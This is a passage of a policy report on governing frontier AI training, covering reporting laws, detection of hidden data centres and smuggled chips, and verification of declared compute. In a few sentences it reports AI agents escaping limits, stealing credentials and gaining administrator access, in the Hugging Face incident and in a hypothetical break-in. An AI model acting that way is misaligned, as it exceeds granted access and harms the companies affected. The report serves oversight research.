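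Under SB 53, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. These summaries are the only routine documents through which the state might learn of a model before its release. They start late because, on a literal reading, a model becomes a "frontier model" only when its training has passed 10^26 FLOP, and a company has nothing to summarise until it has assessed the model.

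An employee could inform the government sooner. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The forbidden internet access that one OpenAI team saw in May might have qualified. But the protection applies only when an employee already sees such a danger, so it wouldn't cover a report that an ordinary run had started.

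Deadlines for reporting incidents vary more. California's SB 53 allows 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, the same limit as in the FRONTIER Act. Early reports may contain errors, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let developers amend them. A 72-hour deadline is better than a 15-day one for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which the agents took two days to get from stolen credentials to administrator access.

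How a law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition for both loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights. A break-in by escaped agents would probably count as a loss of control under the bill if the model's training had already passed 10^26 FLOP.

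### Who may read the reports

BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. California officials can still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

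Each additional recipient of a report is another place it could leak from. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and risk summaries, which could put the same sensitive document in dozens of offices. But a federal agency could not quietly ignore a warning that other officials had also read. Sharing seems worth the risk for incidents, where several authorities may need to act. The case for sharing a schedule of future runs is weaker, because it would be valuable to a spy and of little use to most attorneys general.

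Developers can black out parts of the documents they publish. In California, a developer has to explain its redactions and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the full version to the Commerce Department, so that at least one official could check whether the redactions were justified.

EU officials must protect confidential information in a notification, but the Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can notice when a well-known model is missing.

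### What silence costs

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Renting the chips in the standard example costs about $139 million, so the largest fine for a single violation is less than 1% of that. The penalties section covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million.

New York will fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In South Korea the maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines in the first year. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

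The American bills tend to use daily fines, so the total grows with the delay. The FRONTIER Act would treat each day of a reporting violation as a separate offence, with a fine of up to $1 million a day. Under the Secure AI Act, a developer that refused to give the NSA access would get seven days' warning, then pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the NSA's guidance.

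The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, with a fine of $10,000 for each day of non-compliance. That is a weak penalty, since renting 29,000 H100s costs about $1.4 million a day. The authority would also learn very little about training from the statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its training runs. New York requires a similar statement.

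Fines deter companies less when they don't expect to be caught. Anyone can see that a released model has no transparency report, but the authority won't know that a developer has failed to give notice of a training run unless it has another way to learn of the run. The penalty for failing to give notice should therefore be much larger than the penalty for a late document. None of the American laws makes this distinction, because none requires notice of a run.

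### The rules compared

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Notice of a training run is not one of these three elements.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Notice before or during training? | What the authority receives, and when |
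|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal (US) | Revoked; proposal never finalised | Yes | Quarterly email covering the next six months; answers to questions within 30 days |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | Risk summaries every three months; transparency report at release; incidents within 15 days |
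| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No, only a statement about the company | Much the same as California; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's law | Enacted | Not among its main elements | Transparency documents, safety framework and incident reports |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | In force, with fines on hold | No | Results of risk management once the total reaches 10^26 FLOP |
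| Order 14409 (US) | In force, voluntary | Only if the developer chooses | Possible talks during development; access up to 30 days before release to partners |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill | No, only a statement about the company | Risk summaries every three months; transparency report at release; incidents within 72 hours |
| Secure AI Act (US) | Bill | No | Entry in a public register before release; the model itself 21 days before release |

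King & Spalding thought Warner's bills had little chance of passing in the current Congress. If a federal bill hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One run and its authorities

The timeline follows a hypothetical American company with several billion dollars in revenue and customers in Europe and South Korea. In 2027 the company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s. The third column uses the rules that will apply in 2027 if nothing changes, and the last shows what BIS would have learned if its proposal had taken effect.

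| Date in 2027 | Event | What authorities learn | Under the Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company approves the run and books the chips | Nothing yet | Nothing; the last notice was due on 15 January |
| 15 February | | EU: notice due, with the estimated total | |
| 15 April | | | BIS: first notice of the run |
| 1 May | Training starts | | |
| 15 May | | | BIS: answers due, if it sent questions at once |
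| 15 July | | | BIS: second notice, with changes |
| 9 August | The total passes 10^26 FLOP | South Korea: risk-management duties may begin | |
| 20 August | Agents break into another company's servers; nobody is hurt | EU: a report, if the harm is serious enough. California: probably nothing | |
| 29 August | Training ends and staff start using the model | | |
| 1 September | | NSA: access, if the company volunteers and the model is covered | |
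| 30 September | | California and New York: risk summary, if the company has assessed the model | |
| 1 October | Trusted partners start using the model | California and New York: transparency report, unless the partners are mainly evaluating the model | |
| 15 October | | | BIS: third notice; it can ask for test results |
| 1 November | Public release | Everyone: transparency report, if it isn't out already | |

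The Commission learns of the run 75 days before it starts. California may not learn of the model until 30 September, 152 days after the start and a month after training ends. Federal officials could learn of it at any time from February onwards, or not at all, depending on what the company decides to tell them.

Under the Commerce proposal, BIS would have received notice 16 days before training, because the company approved its plan just after a filing date. The detailed answers would have arrived two weeks into training. Had the company approved the run on 10 January, BIS would have had three and a half months' notice. An authority could reasonably ask for both a two-week deadline like the EU's, which doesn't depend on quarterly filing dates, and quarterly confirmations, which make it harder to forget a run or leave one out.

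The bills in Congress would change the later part of the timeline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the break-in by 23 August if it discovered it the day it happened. If the break-in happened on 1 August instead, the model's total training compute would still be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the act, read literally, would not cover the incident. The Secure AI Act would give the NSA the model by 11 October, or by 10 September if giving trusted partners access already counts as putting it on the market.

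Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that gave power companies confidential access to a model so they could repair their software might therefore have to publish a transparency report the same day. The FRONTIER Act would let the company delay publication for a confidential deployment like this, as long as the Commerce Department received the report on time.

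California could close most of its own gap with a small amendment. The Office of Emergency Services already has a confidential channel for the quarterly summaries, and SB 53 already defines a frontier developer by what it intends to train. The legislature could require each summary to list the runs the company has under way or plans to start within six months, and require an update within two weeks if the company approves a new one. In the imagined case, the state would then have known about the run by 15 February, the same day as the Commission.

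## Finding out who has enough chips, including in hidden data centres

To find developers who don't report their runs, an authority needs its own list of everyone with enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The standard run uses 29,000 H100s for 100 days, but about 8,000 could do the same work in a year. A list that only included developers with at least 29,000 chips would therefore miss those who could train for longer on a much smaller cluster.

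### Following the chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips through their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. A secret data centre could be almost anywhere, but the chips in it come from a handful of factories. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include a registry of chip locations.

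Sales records are the obvious starting point for a registry, and outsiders can already reconstruct much of what they contain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts from NVIDIA's published revenue, which included $102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025. It then uses prices and comments from NVIDIA's earnings reports to estimate how many chips of each type the company sold. An authority that could demand invoices wouldn't have to rely on such estimates, but it would need invoices from several companies because NVIDIA isn't the only large supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with the computing power of 2 million H100s.

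Sales records identify the first buyer of the chips, but not always where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is more than 30 times the number needed for the standard run.

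Somebody also has to count the chips after delivery. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) discusses a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The allegation that the rest went to China is unproven, but the roughly 50,000 missing chips would be more than enough for the standard run, and invoices alone would not have revealed the gap.

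Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips. If data centre owners let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Each chip could also report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracts it can make another device answer from somewhere else.

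### Registering clusters and checking cloud customers

A government can also require anyone with a large cluster to register it. The Commerce Department's abandoned proposal set its threshold too high to cover the standard cluster. A threshold ten times lower, at 10^19 operations per second (10,000 H100s at 16 bits), would cover every cluster that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in less than 290 days. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared go much lower. One would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which would cover many university departments.

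A register of owners doesn't show who is renting the chips. Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, would require cloud companies to find out. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

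The rule appears to have stalled before the department issued a final version. It rested partly on the revoked Order 14110 and partly on an order about foreign hackers that President Trump signed in January 2021. The older order could probably still support the identity checks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme to learn how China is using computing power, which suggests that nothing adequate is in place.

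Cloud checks could cover a lot of computing capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China at 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Such rentals are generally legal under American export controls, so customs officers have no reason to flag them.

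The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, which left a large gap for an authority interested in all big runs. An American startup could have rented 29,000 chips from an American provider without either company telling the government. The checks also don't cover companies that train on their own chips, and they rely on providers to recognise front companies.

### Electricity, permits and accounts

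The standard cluster draws 50 to 65 MW day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, so a constant load of that size stands out in a utility's records. But Koopmanschap and Barten mention that refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges, factories that run continuously and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each, which is more than the standard run needs. Officials would have to visit many of these places to rule them out, but a national authority could do that in a few months.

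Some sites generate their own power, at least at first, so grid records would understate their use, but construction records can help. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database, American sites normally need air quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and any gas turbines need them too. The applications often give the owner, the address and the number of buildings planned. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, although this is less reliable for the largest AI sites. Permits can also reveal a site before anything is visible in satellite images.

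Company accounts are less useful. Epoch AI puts the average capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the roughly 42 MW in the standard example would cost about $1.6 billion. That would be obvious in a startup's accounts but easy to miss in those of a company building several large sites. Private companies publish even less. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the biggest tenant of China's data centres files no American annual report and that several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

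### Estimating a site's capacity from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most informative because almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre without the owner's help, as Huawei's Horinger site shows. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes most of the calculation, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives details for individual buildings.

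1. Satellite images showed nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. Those in the northern zone had far fewer cooling towers, so Epoch AI excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.
2. Four finished buildings had dense cooling. From the type, size and number of units, Epoch AI estimated that these buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment.
3. Epoch AI multiplied this by the reported share of racks in use in the district, about 76%, which gives roughly 216 MW. One building was not yet running, which left 170 MW.
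4. Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, suggested about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. A 910C performs like about 0.76 of an H100, so the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Images also helped show which buildings were running. In one, water vapour hung over a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured fringes, a sign that they were moving, because the camera records each colour at a different moment. Cars were parked outside one of the buildings.

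The 90% range for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This uncertainty hardly matters for listing who could perform 10^26 FLOP, because the site could do it in 80 days at the low estimate and 21 days at the high one. It would be a serious problem for estimating how many models Huawei could train in a year.

Epoch AI's cooling model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers at a Google site in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with other estimates, they were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. This range probably understates the model's error, since Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate.

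Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Documents such as the Omaha permit are useful even when the images are good.

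The bigger limitation is coverage. In March 2025, the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data centre database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The 96 sites in the database average 157 MW of IT power, nearly four times what the standard run needs. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites and acknowledges that many below 100 MW could be missing. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret, but an authority that found one would still have to work out who was using it.

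### What a hidden site would need

A developer doing the standard run in secret could fit the chips in about 6,000 square metres, less than a football pitch, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100s. The computing equipment would need a little over 40 MW. Two cooling towers like those in Omaha, or about 35 air-cooled chillers of 1.4 MW each, could remove the heat.

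Building the site would take a sizeable workforce. The Stargate site in Abilene, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In proportion to its planned power, the smaller site would need about 150 workers, though small sites usually need more per megawatt.

The run would also need technicians. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 (cited in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At the same rate per chip, 29,000 H100s would have about 14 interruptions a day, or nearly 1,400 over the run. Software can handle some of these, but people have to clean optical fibres and replace failed parts. The site would probably need a few dozen technicians working in shifts, as well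 as guards and electricians. The AI researchers could work elsewhere.

Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site unlikely, mainly because of this need for constant repairs. A sealed capsule on the seabed would have to come up for repairs or carry so many spare parts that the project would become very expensive. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable it would need, and commercial ships carry transponders that others can track. The researchers think a developer would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as part of another industry.

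On land, the standard site would be large enough to find if nobody tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. In its test sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small and does not show how well the program would detect deliberately concealed sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They base this on judgement rather than a measured detection rate, and admit that concealment needs more study.

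An inspector would do best to combine sources. A site with a high electricity bill or cooling towers on the roof might be a factory, but a factory should also have deliveries of raw materials and products to sell, and it would have little reason to have 29,000 AI chips.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Satellite images and public information are only supplements. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

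A simple formula shows how much this matters. If n people know that a site is undeclared, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, then

probability of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 200 people know about a hidden data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one does so is 87%. With 50 people, it falls to 39%. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, it is only 18% even with 200 people. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real probabilities and colleagues influence one another.

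Many of the people at a hidden site would not know that anything was wrong, since a worker such as an electrician may not know whether the owner filed a report. A whistleblower scheme would work better if an authority published a list of registered sites for workers to check, but publishing it would also help spies and thieves find valuable models.

### How many chips escape the records

Chip smuggling into China is the best available evidence of how much hardware can leave the official supply chain unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and is enough for 23 clusters for the standard run, while the low estimate is enough for ten.

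Epoch AI estimated this figure using two methods. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations allege went missing or were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The central estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

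The most uncertain number is the share of chip diversion that gets detected. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling. Other estimates of the number of diverted chips are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2025. The overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because both the ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch AI's own seller calculation build on the Center's work.

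Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

These chips are missing from American records, so they are hidden from an American authority even if they aren't in secret buildings. Selling them is legal in China, and many may be in ordinary data centres that the Chinese government knows about.

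### At home and in an unwilling country

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by the cooperation they need. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some depend on rules about the chips themselves. An authority with suitable laws can use all of them in its own country and then send an inspector. If another country refuses access, the authority is mostly limited to satellites, spies and what it can learn about chip shipments from elsewhere.

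| Source | Hidden 29,000-chip site at home | The same site in an unwilling country |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | Good chance, if someone checks deliveries | Misses smuggled chips and many made locally |
| Cluster register | Useful as a list to compare with other records | None, unless the country shares it |
| Cloud customer checks | Finds tenants, but not owners using their own chips | Covers only runs on cooperating foreign clouds |
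| Electricity records | Good chance, unless the site makes its own power or shares a factory's supply | No access without the utility's help |
| Construction permits | Good chance, if the builder files honestly | Varies; many are not public |
| Satellite and thermal images | Good chance if the cooling is visible; a visit can settle doubts | The same images, but no visit |
| Company accounts | Poor, except for small companies | Very poor |
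| Whistleblowers | Fair, with legal protection and rewards | Poor where the state punishes them |
| Intelligence agencies | Legal limits on domestic spying | Possibly the best source; capabilities are secret |

The ratings are rough, but they suggest that the standard run would be difficult to hide in a country whose officials compared their records. Detection is harder when a hostile government helps with the concealment, because it controls the utilities and permits and can keep aircraft away from a suspected site.

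The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that American intelligence agencies prioritize finding out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. It suggested using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. It compared the task to tracking material for nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly useful because AI chips have far more civilian uses and their owners replace them every few years.

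An international agreement could give inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. Analysts would then only need to use satellite images to draw up a manageable list of sites to visit, which is much easier than proving from the images what a building contains.

### Efficient chips make a smaller target

Chip efficiency largely determines how big the hidden site has to be. The table scales the IT power of three real sites to the computing capacity of 29,000 H100s.

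| Site used for comparison | Main chips | IT power for 29,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 61 MW |
| Google Omaha | Several generations of Google TPU | 35 MW |
| Colossus 2 | Largely recent NVIDIA chips | 25 MW |

The Omaha row uses Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which gives 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW. A hidden site with Huawei's chips would need well over twice the power of one with chips like those at Colossus 2. Smuggled NVIDIA chips could therefore give a Chinese developer capacity that no American register lists, at a site that is harder to see than one with Huawei's chips.

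The standard run now needs close to 10 MW, the level below which Clymer's program failed. Its servers need about 23 MW on GB300 chips with 16-bit numbers and about half that with 8-bit numbers. Running for 200 days instead of 100 would halve the power again, to about 6 MW. In theory, 23 racks of Vera Rubin chips could do the 8-bit run in 100 days. They would draw less than 6 MW even at 250 kilowatts per rack, which is far more than the 144 kilowatts that 72 GB300s draw.

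A 100-day training run of 10^25 FLOP on GB300s, using 16-bit numbers, needs only about 2.3 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that data centres of around 1 MW use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so satellite images would do little to help an inspector identify them.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to hold up better than searching for buildings, because a registry tracks each chip however few a run needs. But smaller orders can still escape attention. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes one in which a broker arranged an order of about 2,400 chips for $120 million, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by NVIDIA. The 8-bit run on Vera Rubin chips would take fewer, about 1,650.

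## Checking that a declared run is what the developer says it is

Suppose an inspector has to check a developer's report of a training run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the developer, the model has 500 billion active weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. Reinforcement learning added 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run took 140 days on 29,000 H100s.

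A developer might understate a run's computing total to keep it below a threshold or conceal how large a model the company has, or overstate it to account for chips that were really training a second, undeclared model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an auditor's work into checking that the computing the auditor can see went where the company claims, and checking that there is no other computing the auditor can't see. Verifying a declared total mainly involves the first task.

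### Figures that should agree

The cheapest check needs only paperwork. If the reported total is right, and the developer used 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the inspector should find:

- about 97 million hours of chip time
- a bill of about $194 million, if the developer rented the chips at $2 an hour
- roughly 145 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the computing equipment, before cooling
- model files and training settings that match the declared number of weights and tokens

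Erben and colleagues would add a third estimate, based on energy use, to the hardware-based and model-based estimates. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

For this run, a factor of two either way gives a range from 7 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26, so the comparison can't confirm that the total exceeded 10^26. It would catch a crude lie or an official's use of the wrong speed from a datasheet.

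Chip time sets a firmer limit on the size of a run. In 140 days, 29,000 H100s can perform at most 3.5 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 1.75 × 10^26 at 50% utilisation, which is very good. Both figures double with 8-bit numbers, so the inspector needs to know the number format, which isn't on the invoice or the electricity bill.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates doesn't detect fraud, because a developer can falsify its figures so that they agree. Records from other companies make such falsification harder. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance, but their records give only an upper limit on the size of a run, since a customer may have used the same chips for other work. These records help less when the developer owns its chips or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider, as Google's developers do.

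An authority could make these comparisons now if it had the power to request the documents, as the European Commission does. California would first have to ask for the total, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what others can verify today or in the near future, but an inspector still depends heavily on the developer's own records to verify the allocation.

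### Auditing the compute logs

The next step is to examine those records in detail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. So that this share can be checked, each AI company would keep a database accounting for all the chip-hours it uses. The system would work in four steps.

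1. The company logs each job with its chip type, chip-hours, time and user. Entries for research jobs also identify the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not.
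3. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the second group, with larger projects more likely to appear.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The sampling works well against large deceptions. If 10% of the computing in the second group really belonged in the first, 30 draws would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including some of it. If only 2% did, the chance would fall to 45%, but ten disclosures of 30 draws each over a 140-day run would raise it to over 99%. Detection also depends on somebody recognising from the description that the project is in the wrong group.

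An inspector could adapt the same database to a single run by adding up every job that contributed to the model. Dean and Larsen count the attempts a model produces during reinforcement learning as internal inference, so an inspector who added up only the research jobs would leave them out.

The logged hours plus the idle hours must also equal the number of chips multiplied by the time they were available. A company that wants to hide work therefore has to label it falsely, report the chips as idle, or use chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Power records would help detect chips falsely reported as idle, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

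Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet tested the system against a determined cheat. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

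If the 6% error is a share of the company's total compute, a developer with 500,000 H100s could misreport about 100 million chip-hours over 140 days and stay within that error. That is more than the 97 million chip-hours the whole declared run used. Log audits could therefore be good enough to show how a company divides its compute and still miss a run of this size. An auditor checking one declared run should work from that run's own jobs, where a 6% error would be only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

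### Re-running pieces of the training

A log shows that chips were busy on a job with a certain name. To confirm what the job computed, an inspector can repeat part of it. Most current proposals for doing this build on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which combined three measures: snapshots on the chips, a transcript of the training, and a directory of who owns each chip. (Chinchilla was a language model made by DeepMind.)

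1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy that changes if anyone alters it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, meaning full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
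3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights.
5. The inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights.

Random inspection keeps the number of visits low. Shavit calculates that, for a company with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit. This assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The calculation uses twice the limit because a snapshot from before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. In the example, only the last two-sevenths of the run took place above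 10^26 FLOP. Catching smaller violations would require inspecting more chips.

Re-running segments is affordable, since repeating 1% of the example run would take 1,000 H100s about 40 days and cost around $2 million. But re-running random segments alone is a poor test of the total compute. Suppose the run actually used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer cut 6 × 10^25 from the middle of the transcript. If the transcript has 10,000 segments, only the one where the weights suddenly jump is false. An inspector who re-ran 100 random segments would have a 1% chance of choosing it.

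An inspector has two good ways to detect that part of a run is missing from the transcript. The first is to measure how far the weights moved in every segment, which takes little computation, and re-run the segments where they moved unusually far. A developer could avoid a conspicuous jump by spreading the missing work over many segments, but if even a tenth of the segments were false, 100 random re-runs would almost certainly include one. The second is to compare the snapshots on the chips with the transcript. About 30% of the snapshots would come from the missing part of the run and match nothing in the transcript.

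Inspectors need to check a run's starting weights separately, because a developer could present the second half of a long run as a complete run that started from scratch. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that an inspector can regenerate them. Lawful training that starts from an existing model would also need a transcript for that model.

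Reinforcement learning is harder to replay than pre-training. The model produces its own training data as it goes by attempting tasks, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance, and the attempts may depend on outside software that has since changed. An inspector could repeat the weight updates from saved attempts, but wouldn't know how many others the developer had discarded. Discarded attempts don't affect the weights, but they can use a lot of compute.

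### What later work has solved and broken

Shavit took the idea of re-running segments from "proof of learning", a method for showing that someone trained the model they claim as theirs. Other researchers had already found ways to forge such proofs. Verifying a declared run is harder, because the developer knows the true history and might use more computing on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit left a secure method as an open problem. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run among the unsolved research tasks.

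Later designs have made forgery harder by fixing the order of events. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first combines the hashes of its checkpoints into a single hash and puts it on a public ledger. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments the checker will re-run, so the developer can't prepare those segments specially. The developer can delete the other segments after each draw to save storage. The draws come at the end of each pass through the data, but large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once, so a long run would need more frequent draws. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar order but assumes that the training task is public, which few commercial developers would accept.

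Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the model at every training step and replay a few steps at random. They designed the fingerprint to reveal changes to even a few weights. Their system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. On the example run, 19% more chip time would cost about $37 million. The largest model they tested had 2 billion weights, 1/250 of the number the example model uses for each token. The practical version also works only if the trainer can't alter or imitate disguised software on its own machines, which is a lot to assume of a company with hundreds of expert programmers.

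### Why chips don't give the same answer twice

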